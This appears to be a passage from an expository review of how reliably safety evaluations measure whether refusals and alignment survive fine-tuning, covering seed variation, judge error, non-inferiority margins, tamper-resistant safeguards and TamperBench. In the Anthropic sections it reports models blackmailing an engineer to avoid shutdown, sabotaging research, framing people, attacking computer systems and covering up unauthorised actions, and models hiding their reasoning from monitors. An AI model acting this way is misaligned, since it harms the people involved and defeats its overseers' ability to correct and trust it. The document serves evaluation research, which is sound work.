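Manoranjan and colleagues correctly write that this "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining". Their significance tests don't substitute for it either, because they measure how results vary across prompts while the trained model stays the same.

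The main helpfulness result for Llama would probably hold if the model were retrained. On the full test set, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 89.7% of the time and the original's 9.1%. The comparison between training a model on its own revised answers and training it on a larger model's answers is less reliable. For Qwen3.5 27B, the share judged more helpful than the original was 62.4% with its own answers and 58.1% with the larger model's. Another training run could plausibly reverse this 4.3-point gap. For Phi-4, the paper's text says the model's own answers worked better, but the detailed results show the opposite, with 64.5% for its own answers and 74.2% for the larger model's.

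Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Changing the seed of the safety training had little effect on which jailbreaks worked, but starting from a new pretraining run had a large effect. When they compared two pretraining datasets using one model for each, they got the wrong order in nearly a quarter of cases. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as Fraser and colleagues did, can therefore miss a large source of variation. This matters more for drawing general conclusions about a training method than for fine-tuning one particular released model.

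### The judge

Judges make mistakes, and their error rates differ between models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, collected more than five million answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack and scored them with two widely used judges. How much the judges disagreed depended on the model, with discrepancies of up to 24%, and varied considerably even among four models all derived from Mistral 7B. This is a problem for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because training can change a model's answering style, which can change the judge's error rate.

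One example from Beyer and colleagues is a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. By their reading of the chart, an automatic judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a highly significant difference. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that isn't significant. The judge had underestimated how safe both models' answers were, but by much more for Claude.

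Larsen isolated some of the judge's own randomness. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times, yet in nine of them the judge labeled the identical answers differently. An error that a judge makes every time is harder to notice. When Chang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, the estimated jailbreak success rate fell by almost half.

A judge can also classify compliance correctly without measuring how harmful the answer is. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Average toxicity rose after Mistral was trained on Dolly but changed much less for Llama, even though Llama was complying with more requests. In one case, Llama responded to a request for insults with a remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as fulfilling the request.

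The same problem affects research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the reported rates of misalignment are sensitive to the few questions used, the choice of judge and the cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned.

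### The prompt and the temperature

The text around a request can affect safety scores more than the training seed does. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on math problems with three seeds, then tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. They varied whether the prompt included the developer's safety instructions, both in training and in testing. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a fully harmful answer, with standard deviations across seeds.

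| | Tested with a plain chat prompt | Tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the plain chat prompt | 11.0 ± 0.8 | 1.1 ± 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the safety prompt | 6.8 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 2.5 |

Training with the safety prompt looks better in the first column of results and far worse in the second. The gaps are too large to come from differences between random seeds, so more training runs would only have made each ranking look more certain. When Lyu and colleagues left out the tokens marking the start and end of a user's turn, the models fine-tuned with the plain chat prompt gave harmful answers to 34.1% of the same requests.

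Beyer and colleagues found similar effects with an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and permitted characters, and fell to 47% without a system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation). They used only 100 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 47% is unlikely to be.

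Temperature has no consistent effect on safety scores. Fraser and colleagues' Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped, so a test of only one model could have shown the reverse. Their Mistral models showed no clear difference. Larsen found that full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. Beyer and colleagues object to the common practice of testing only at temperature 0, because people normally use chatbots at higher temperatures.

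### Direction, size and ranking

The open models in these studies generally became more harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and the increases were often much larger than the differences between seeds. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with the plain chat prompt, for instance, the increase was ten times the standard deviation. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size varies between experiments. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the increase was 15.8 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca in one paper and 8.3 points after fine-tuning on math problems in another, though the two papers used different tests.

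Safety scores can even improve after fine-tuning when the developer controls the training. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca through OpenAI's service, and the resulting models were less harmful on average than the original. OpenAI logged a safety check before each model became available and may have added other protections. The result is useful to customers of that service, but it doesn't show the effect of the training alone.

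Ranking two mitigations is harder than detecting the damage, because the difference between them is often smaller than the damage. *DACE* (2026) found a difference large enough to rank two methods that train a model against an automated attacker. On the main safety measures, the gap between the methods was 10 to 100 times the variation between seeds, so the ranking is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model tested with three seeds per method. The paper treats the small differences in following instructions and answering harmless requests as noise. It reports only single runs for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

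## Do claims that a safety property survives further training hold up?

Showing that further training preserved a model's safety takes much more evidence than showing that it removed it. A single drop is enough to show that safety can be lost, if it is larger than chance would produce (Fraser and colleagues' seeds differed by up to nine points). More runs and tests can't undo that finding. A preservation claim means that no important drop occurs in any of the runs, stages and tests it covers, and researchers can check only some of them.

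How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what it covers. "This model still refuses harmful requests" is about one set of weights, and a large enough test can settle it for requests of the kind tested. "This training method preserves refusal" also covers models that nobody has trained yet, and it is easy to make this broader claim after testing only the narrower one.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

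Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before further training and 90 of 100 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the results are consistent with no change but also with a drop of 12 points. A researcher might still report that refusal was preserved because the difference isn't significant. A test with only 50 requests would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so this reasoning favors researchers who test less.

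Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works about as well as the standard one. They use non-inferiority testing. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. Afterwards, they calculate an interval for the loss and claim success only if the whole interval is below the margin.

With a margin of three points, the model in the example fails because its interval reaches 12. If the test had 2,000 requests and the refusal rates were 95% and 94%, the interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4 points and the model would pass. With 10,000 requests and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The drop would then be statistically significant and still within the margin, so a paper could correctly report both that the refusal rate fell and that it fell by less than three points.

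These intervals treat the two tests as independent. Pairing the results by request usually narrows them, as it can with task orders. If a model refuses 95% of 1,000 requests both before and after further training, treating the tests as independent gives an interval of ±1.9 points. If only ten refusals turned into answers and ten answers into refusals, pairing shrinks the interval to ±0.9 points.

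The margin is a matter of judgment. A fall in refusals from 99% to 97% is two points, but it triples the number of harmful requests that the model answers. Researchers also need to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the model passes. When training has many stages, the safest approach is to measure the loss from the checkpoint that first had the property. If each of five stages lowers refusals by two points, every stage passes a three-point margin, but the final model has lost ten points.

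### How many clean runs?

A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs. Suppose a team repeats the further training with five seeds, and refusal falls by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. The interval for the average drop is −1.5 to 3.5 points, which extends beyond a three-point margin. Ten runs with the same average and spread would give −0.4 to 2.4 points, which is within the margin.

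The average loss can be small even when retraining occasionally causes a severe one. If 19 of 20 retrained models lose nothing and the last loses 40 points, the average drop is two points. Someone who plans to train and release one model needs to know how often the property disappears, as well as the average loss.

Suppose each retrained model loses the property with probability p. The chance that all of n models keep it is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still give n clean runs at least 5% of the time is

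p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the share of retrained models that would lose the property.

| Retrained models, all of which kept the property | Upper bound on the share that would lose it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

One clean run rules out only very high failure rates. Even five clean runs, more runs than most of the papers discussed so far report, are compatible with a method that fails almost half the time.

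The bound is a limit rather than an estimate, and it can seem absurdly pessimistic because it uses only the fact that each model passed, not by how much. If five models refuse between 95% and 96% of requests, and the team would count anything below 85% as a loss, most people would reasonably expect a sixth model to pass too. That assumes the sixth run will resemble the first five, which isn't always true. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs had sudden spikes in training error that the others lacked. If a fifth of all runs go wrong, a team that does five runs will see no failures about a third of the time.

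The runs also have to vary in the ways the claim covers. A company that says its model's refusals survive customers' fine-tuning is making a claim about many datasets. Fifty-nine runs with different seeds on one customer's data would give strong evidence only about that customer. And if the company tests only the first and last checkpoints, the model could have lost its refusals and recovered them in between, even if every run passes.

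### Two safeguards over five seeds

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can't stop users from fine-tuning away the refusals. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested two of them again. (The lead author, Xiangyu Qi, is not the Qi who led the EvoLM experiments.)

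The first safeguard, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers become close to random noise. Its developers had reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Their experiment contained no deliberate randomness, because the code didn't shuffle the fine-tuning data and the model always gave its most likely answer in the test. Qi and colleagues used the same released model, code, data and scoring, and changed only the randomness, by shuffling the fine-tuning data and running each attack with five seeds.

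The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, and the team reproduced them after turning shuffling off again. But at two of the settings tested in the original paper, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one that had gone through the same attack. The published numbers were accurate for one ordering of the data, but some other orderings gave a very different result. Repeating the original experiment a hundred times wouldn't have revealed this, because every repeat would have used the same ordering and n in the formula above would still have been 1.

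The second safeguard, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), makes a model unlearn hazardous knowledge and then trains it to resist attempts to restore that knowledge. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated three of these on a version protected against biological misuse, using a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The original paper reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Those figures again fell within the range of results Qi and colleagues got over five seeds, but the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

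Five runs are enough to show that these safeguards can fail, but not how often. If one of five attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

The outcome also depended on the training software. The same attacks on both safeguards worked more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used public library instead of each team's own code. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% in the standard test format but over 45% when Qi's team put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers, so the standard test had missed knowledge the model still had. TAR's developers meanwhile released a second version, after finding biology texts among the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. That version's score did not rise in the chat format.

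Installing a safeguard is itself further training, so it can damage any safety the model already had. Qi and colleagues measured this too. In the next table, higher values are better in the first two rows and worse in the last two.

| | Before TAR | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
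| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Both versions answered more harmful requests in general than the original model. Qi and colleagues suspect that training against biological misuse made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. The second version also often replied with nonsense to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. Researchers who measured only the hazardous-knowledge score would have concluded that safety had improved and missed that the model refused fewer harmful requests.

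### Accidents and attackers

Qi and colleagues distinguish two claims that the word "durable" can cover: that a safeguard won't be removed by accident when someone fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose, and that it will withstand anything an adversary might do to remove it. RepNoise and TAR were both meant to meet the second, worst-case standard, within stated limits, so the team tested them against it.

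The same runs can support a claim that a safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning and refute a claim that it survives an attack. If a safeguard fails in one fine-tuning run out of five, an ordinary user has an 80% chance of keeping the protection, which may be much better than having no safeguard. An attacker who runs the training ten times and keeps the most harmful model has an 89% chance of at least one success. The average over seeds is therefore informative about accidents, but the worst seed matters more for attacks. Even the worst of five seeds is a lenient measure, because an attacker can run more than five.

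The formula for clean runs helps only with the average case. Fifty-nine failed attempts with one attack would show that this attack rarely works, but an attacker can switch to another. Qi and colleagues recommend limiting worst-case claims to attacks that the developers have described and thoroughly tested. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert using common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

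The RepNoise paper noted that certain fine-tuning settings could break its safeguard, and the TAR paper reported that one type of fine-tuning largely broke its own, although its conclusions gave this little weight. Qi and colleagues credit both projects as early progress. They accept that later versions may do better and that even the current ones may force some attackers to use more resources. They also think a safeguard that only reduces accidental damage would be worth having. But they object to presenting evidence about a few attacks as evidence of general durability.

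### One test suite for 21 models

Two re-tested safeguards are a small sample of the dozens that exist. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that safeguards are nearly impossible to compare from their papers. It lists which of three common safety tests the developers of four well-known defenses used, and no two defenses had a test in common. The attacks also differed. The paper cites a review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while in other groups' tests the best defenses resisted several hundred.

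TamperBench applies the same attacks and the same scoring to every model. The main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks on the model's refusals. Each combination of model and attack gets a search of 40 trials, and the most harmful result counts, provided the model has lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to give useful help.

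Harmfulness here is a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For all 21 models, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, including TAR. For these five, Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by the defenses' developers, so poor re-implementation can't explain the high scores. They conclude that current defenses of this type largely fail when attackers can search for good settings.

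Hossain and colleagues also used the common tests to compare how well base models and their post-trained versions resisted tampering. The two seemed to differ, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3. A paper that studied only one of these families could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Nine attacks with 40 trials each allow up to 360 attempts per model, so the highest score will be partly luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain scores above 0.74 for every model, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

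The check on lost abilities is fairly rough too. The knowledge test had 560 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about two points. The permitted 10% loss from that score is four points, so some of the selected models may have lost more than the limit allows. The results also rest on one measure of harmfulness. Hossain and colleagues defend this by showing that increases in it correlate with increases in three other safety measures, but only moderately (0.54 to 0.71), so another measure might rank the defenses differently.

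For open-weight models, the worst-case claim that refusal survives any further training is false for everything TamperBench tested. The average-case claim needs separate evidence, because a maximum over hundreds of attempts isn't meant to show the usual result. The situation is more favorable when a company trains its own model and keeps the weights, because it decides what every later stage contains and can add safety training to any of them.

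### Anthropic's test of lasting alignment

Anthropic made a preservation claim about this third situation in May 2026. Its researchers had earlier put AI models into fictional scenarios where a model working as an agent could do something clearly wrong to reach its goal. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. The company calls this behavior agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced it and reports that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

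They first compared kinds of training data. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
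| More of these scenarios with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the most interesting, because those conversations look quite different from the test. The user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment than the models trained on test-like scenarios. (In their introduction, Kutasov and colleagues write that the advice data reduced misalignment to zero, but their later figures imply about 1%.)

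In the fourth row, training on scenarios close to the test nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that this kind of training didn't improve results on the broader assessment. This matters for measuring preservation because, if a later stage includes such data, the test score can stay excellent while the model's behavior elsewhere gets worse. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

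In a second set of experiments, Claude wrote blog posts, articles and stories about AIs that behave well or about its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The team trained a base model on these documents before any chat training. With a large set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The persistence test began with four snapshots of a model of the same class as Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line:

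- The baseline had supervised fine-tuning on general chat and agent data, mostly harmless tasks such as math and coding.
- The second had the constitution documents first, then the same fine-tuning.
- The third had the documents, then high-quality fine-tuning data about avoiding harm.
- The fourth had the documents, then fine-tuning on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

All four snapshots then went through reinforcement learning. The team tested them during training as well as at the end, so a temporary loss of alignment was less likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic reports that the snapshots that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding bad behavior and in showing admirable behavior.

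### What the lead does and doesn't establish

The baseline makes this a much better experiment than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it differs from the second snapshot only in the documents and both had the same later training. The baseline didn't catch up, as it should have if the reinforcement learning alone had been enough to produce good behavior. Anthropic also found that a scaled-down version of its usual alignment training reduced misalignment only slightly and stopped helping early. So the documents probably had an effect that later training didn't erase and couldn't easily produce by itself.

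But for the later training, Kutasov and colleagues chose reinforcement-learning tasks that targeted harmlessness, because these seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. The result therefore shows that the safety property persists when later training also reinforces it. A harder test would reward only performance on coding or other agentic tasks. They don't claim that the effects of their methods would survive every kind of later training. For example, they expect that a model could still learn to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

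The baseline also had less training in total, and none of the four snapshots was trained on an equal quantity of unrelated documents to control for this. Some of the drop in blackmail might come from any extra training before the chat stage, though unrelated documents are very unlikely to explain the full two-thirds reduction. A fifth snapshot trained on such documents could have measured their effect.

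The number of runs is a bigger limitation. The experiment has one snapshot for each recipe. If each snapshot went through reinforcement learning once, each recipe has a single clean run, and the upper bound on how often a run would lose the lead is 95%. Counting the three snapshots with documents as three tests of one idea lowers the bound to 63%, but they aren't fully independent, because their documents were all about the same constitution and their leads were measured against the same baseline. The lead held across three recipes and several kinds of test, so a lucky result is less likely than the bound alone suggests, but the experiment doesn't show how often further training runs would lose it.

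The number of runs matters for the smaller comparisons too. Leaving out a step in the preparation of the advice data raised misalignment from about 1% to 2%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as within the error bars. Leaving out another step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution, raised it to 19%. The second effect is large enough that it would probably appear again if the models were retrained. How to interpret the first depends heavily on whether the error bars cover separately trained models or only repeated tests of one model.

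Anthropic's released models provide another kind of evidence. The company reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic-misalignment test. Those models went through full-scale training, so their good behavior can't be a peculiarity of a small experiment. As evidence of preservation, though, their scores have several weaknesses:

- Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained directly on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.
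- Anthropic changed other training data, tasks and rewards in the same period, so the scores can't show what the documents contributed.
- The company tests models during training and can correct a problem before release. A good final score may mean that alignment lasted or that somebody noticed a loss and repaired it.
- Models whose pretraining began after the scenarios became public may have read about them. The experiments avoided this problem by using models from before publication.

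The same formula also gives an upper bound on the true failure rate of a model with a perfect score. If a model never blackmails anyone in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be 3%. After 1,000 such trials the bound is 0.3%, but only for scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that Opus 4.5's 0% describes its performance on the current tests and doesn't guarantee the same result in other situations.

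Outsiders can test the released Claude models on new scenarios and follow the published recipe, which includes many of the prompts that Anthropic used to generate its data. They can't repeat the persistence test without the four snapshots, the base model and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The most practical check would be to try the method on an open model with several seeds. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) make this easier in *Model Spec Midtraining* by publishing code for a closely related method, in which a model trains on documents about its intended behavior between pretraining and alignment training. They too report a substantial reduction in agentic misalignment. Their result supports the general idea, but it isn't an independent replication, since Kutasov and two other contributors to the Anthropic study also worked on the paper.

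### Lasting and spreading

Seven months later, however, another Anthropic researcher wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey's remark doesn't contradict the persistence result. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that the most obvious kind of training, on examples close to the test, generalized badly, and they presented the advice data and the constitution documents as exceptions. The remark suggests that such exceptions haven't solved the problem in practice. It is a general judgment, not a new experiment on the four snapshots, so it can't show whether their lead would hold up. But it carries some weight because it comes from someone inside the company whose team investigates what Claude models do wrong.

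Good behavior can also last through further training without generalizing to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trace the failures of Claude 4 to training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat, without tools or independent tasks. That training had been enough for models that people used mainly to chat, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 for scenarios in which it acted as an agent. A developer who tested refusal in chat after every later stage could have found no loss, even though the model would still have been willing to blackmail an engineer.

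A before-and-after test can therefore support the claim that a safety property survived training, but only for the situations it includes. Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A perfect score on fictional blackmail scenarios is weak evidence about such behavior, even if the score holds through many stages of training.

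Further training can also make the test less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a developer checks for bad intentions by reading what a model writes before it acts, and finds them in 5% of cases before a training stage and 1% afterwards. The model may have bad intentions less often, or it may have stopped writing down the reasoning that revealed them. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity, partly because it expects tests based on written output to catch less as models improve.

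## What should a paper report so that others can check its comparison?

Readers can find some errors in a comparison without training anything. They can see the slipped row in Cao and Wu's table because the table gives a score for each task order as well as the average. They can't answer other questions because a paper omits one detail, such as how many training examples Wang and colleagues used on the four-task benchmark. Researchers have tried to get such details into papers with charts, shared software and test plans that authors fix in advance.

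### A chart of assumptions and measurements

In 2021, Mundt and colleagues designed the CLEVA-Compass, a circular chart for continual-learning papers on which authors draw one outline for each method. Eleven axes in the center record assumptions, such as whether the method stores old examples, trains on each example only once, or requires a label showing which task each test example belongs to. A ring around the axes lists 15 measures, including task order, stored data, optimization steps, compute time and forgetting, and authors mark the ones they reported.

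The paper's example chart covers five methods that their developers had tested on similar image datasets. OSAKA updates the model as data arrives and must handle unknown classes. FedWeIT spreads training over many devices and tries to limit communication between them. VCL works only if someone supplies the task. A table of forgetting scores would not show these differences. Mundt and colleagues also want authors to mark only what they have tested, because surveys have credited methods with abilities that nobody had demonstrated.

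The chart shows whether authors reported a measure but not its value, so a method with 200 stored images gets the same mark as one with 5,120. It doesn't record where a baseline score came from, so it wouldn't have exposed the copied 28.5. It also omits seeds, error bars and tuning, which Mundt and colleagues leave to the general reproducibility checklist for machine learning. They argue, though, that these details matter even more in continual learning, where task order adds randomness and authors can tune settings separately for each task. They also set up a public repository for completed charts, which at publication held only their own five examples.

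### Shared code

Li and colleagues' LibContinual runs every method through the same code, as TamperBench does for attacks on safeguards. Mundt and colleagues say that two older libraries, Avalanche and Sequoia, help only with rerunning particular experiments, and only if the code specifies details such as data loading and seeds.

Even when methods share code, the library's default settings can suit one of them badly, as they did BiC in Cha and Cho's experiments. A bug in shared code also affects everyone who uses it, as the DeepSpeed bug did. Authors can guard against such bugs by running one baseline in a second toolkit that doesn't share the first one's training code, as Limozin and colleagues did.

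### A test plan fixed in advance

Neither a chart nor a library stops authors from trying many settings and reporting the best result. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, used a procedure meant to prevent this. The paper proposes IEWC, a variant of elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC gives little protection to old examples that the model already fits well, and IEWC corrects this. The main test went as follows:

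1. Wiest wrote down the data splits, methods, candidate settings, number of runs and statistical analysis, then computed a hash of this protocol. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document.
2. Scripts that refuse to load test data chose each method's penalty strength on separate validation data.
3. Once the chosen settings were on file, the code would load the test data, but only if the protocol still matched its hash. It logged every access.
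4. Wiest reported every planned run, whichever method it favored.

The same paper has an earlier set of experiments in which Wiest chose the settings using the reported scores themselves. The table compares the two sets of experiments on ImageNet-R and TRACE, a collection of language tasks. "Weighted" IEWC also gives more weight to old examples that differ from the others.

| Lead over EWC, in points | Settings chosen on the reported scores | Protocol fixed in advance |
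|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, IEWC | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-R, weighted IEWC | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| TRACE, IEWC | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| TRACE, weighted IEWC | 3.0 | −0.6 |

The most impressive language result disappeared under the fixed protocol. Tuning may not be the only reason, because the second TRACE experiment also replaced one of the three datasets and covered all six task orders instead of one. On ImageNet-R, the 95% interval for IEWC's lead is 0.9 to 3.1 points. The interval excludes zero but extends slightly below one point, the threshold for practical importance that Wiest had set in advance.

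A protocol that fixes everything in advance can end the search for settings too early. On ImageNet-R, five of the six methods with a penalty, including EWC and IEWC, did best on validation data at the strongest of the five permitted values. An even stronger penalty might have improved their results and changed the gap between them, but the protocol didn't allow the search to be extended. A protocol could instead include a rule for extending it.

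Readers also have to trust the author about when the hash was computed. A matching hash shows that the protocol hasn't changed since then, but Wiest mentions no outside timestamp that would confirm the date. Posting the hash publicly before the test would solve this, though it wouldn't reveal a trial run on another copy of the test images, which anyone can download.

### An example report

The table below is a short report for an invented preservation claim. A team claims that its new method, M, fine-tunes a chat model without weakening the model's refusals.

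| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With method M, the model still refuses direct harmful requests after training on programming and medical questions. No claim about deliberate attacks. |
| Starting model | A public chat model with 8 billion parameters, exact version given. It refuses 96% of the test requests. |
| Stages | 20,000 programming examples and 20,000 medical ones, two passes over each |
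| Replay budget | No safety examples. The second stage replays 400 stored examples from the first, one for every 16 new ones. The same for every method. |
| Baselines | Sequential fine-tuning with the same replay: re-run. Rival method R: re-run with its developers' code. Rival method S: copied from its own paper, which used other prompts, so not ranked. |
| Tuning | 20 random settings per method, tried on legal and math questions with a separate set of harmful requests |
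| Task orders and seeds | Both orders, five seeds each, so ten runs per method |
| Test | 2,000 harmful requests after each stage, one answer per request. Prompt, temperature and judge model given. People checked 300 of the judge's labels. |
| Released | Checkpoints from the end of both stages of every run, and a label for every answer |
| Margin, posted before the test | The 95% interval for the average drop must stay below 3 points, and no run may lose more than 10 points after either stage. |

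Suppose refusals fall by an average of 1.4 points by the end of training, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and the worst checkpoint loses 5 points. The interval for the average drop is 0.3 to 2.5 points, so the claim passes both parts of the margin. Ten runs with no loss above 10 points are still consistent with up to 26% of future runs losing more than that, and the team should report that percentage beside the average.

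Readers need the re-run baseline to judge method M. If sequential fine-tuning also loses only 1.4 points, this training barely reduces refusals even without method M, so the small loss is not evidence that the method preserves them.

With only three runs and the same average and spread, the interval would be −2.3 to 5.1 points, which includes zero, so the claim would fail. A checklist wouldn't show the difference, because the team could truthfully tick "reports error bars" in both cases. Authors can also tick a box wrongly, much as Cao and Wu counted copied rows among their own repeated runs in a caption.

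### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Repeated training is practical for small experiments. Wiest did all 416 runs that the fixed protocol required on one workstation with a single graphics card. For a large model, repeated training can be too expensive. At the daily cost implied by Ettinger and colleagues' estimate, their nine days of post-training cost about $440,000, so ten repeats would cost about $4.4 million.

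One compromise is to run many seeds on a small model and a few on the large one. On the same data, 20 runs with a billion parameters take less computation than one run with 32 billion. Suppose the small runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the large model varies as much, two of its runs should differ by less than about 4.2 points 95% of the time, so a difference of ten points would show that the small model is a poor guide to the large one's variation. Close agreement would be much weaker evidence that it is a good guide, because even if the large model's standard deviation were twice as large, two runs would be within 4.2 points about two thirds of the time. Small models can also miss failures that occur only at scale, as the training spikes in PolyPythias suggest.

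Pairing requires no extra runs if the methods go through the same task orders anyway. Wiest ran EWC and IEWC on the same ten orders of the ImageNet-R classes. The paired interval for the lead is 0.9 to 3.1 points, and treating the scores as unpaired would widen it to roughly −0.3 to 4.3. Matching the precision of these ten orders without pairing would take about 40 orders per method. Pairing helps less with a before-and-after claim about a single method. Every run starts from the same model, so pairing by request can reduce the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs.

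Releasing the individual answers also takes little storage. In the example report, method M's ten runs produce 40,000 answers, or about 80 megabytes at two kilobytes each, while the weights of a single 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. With the answers, readers can try a different judge and count how many refusals flipped, but they can't find out how the model would respond to new requests or what another training run would have produced. Some of the answers will be harmful, so a team might publish all the labels but share the full text only with researchers it has vetted. Wiest's archive allows similar checking. It holds the saved results behind every table, so a reader can rebuild the tables without retraining. It also holds the records of 635 tuning runs behind the earlier experiments.

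Marking a copied number takes one symbol and a reference. It doesn't make the number comparable, but it tells readers which paper to check.

### Outside assessors for closed models

Outsiders can't repeat the training of a closed model, so they depend on the access its developer gives to testers. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints before release since GPT-4. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls testing only the final checkpoint insufficient. Access to earlier checkpoints lets testers do more than that, but it may not include a checkpoint from every stage of training.

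Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised more in September 2026. He said outside evaluators would have ongoing access similar to an employee's and would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving this access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can "watch models take shape in training". That suggests they can see intermediate checkpoints, but it does not promise that they can test one from each stage. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

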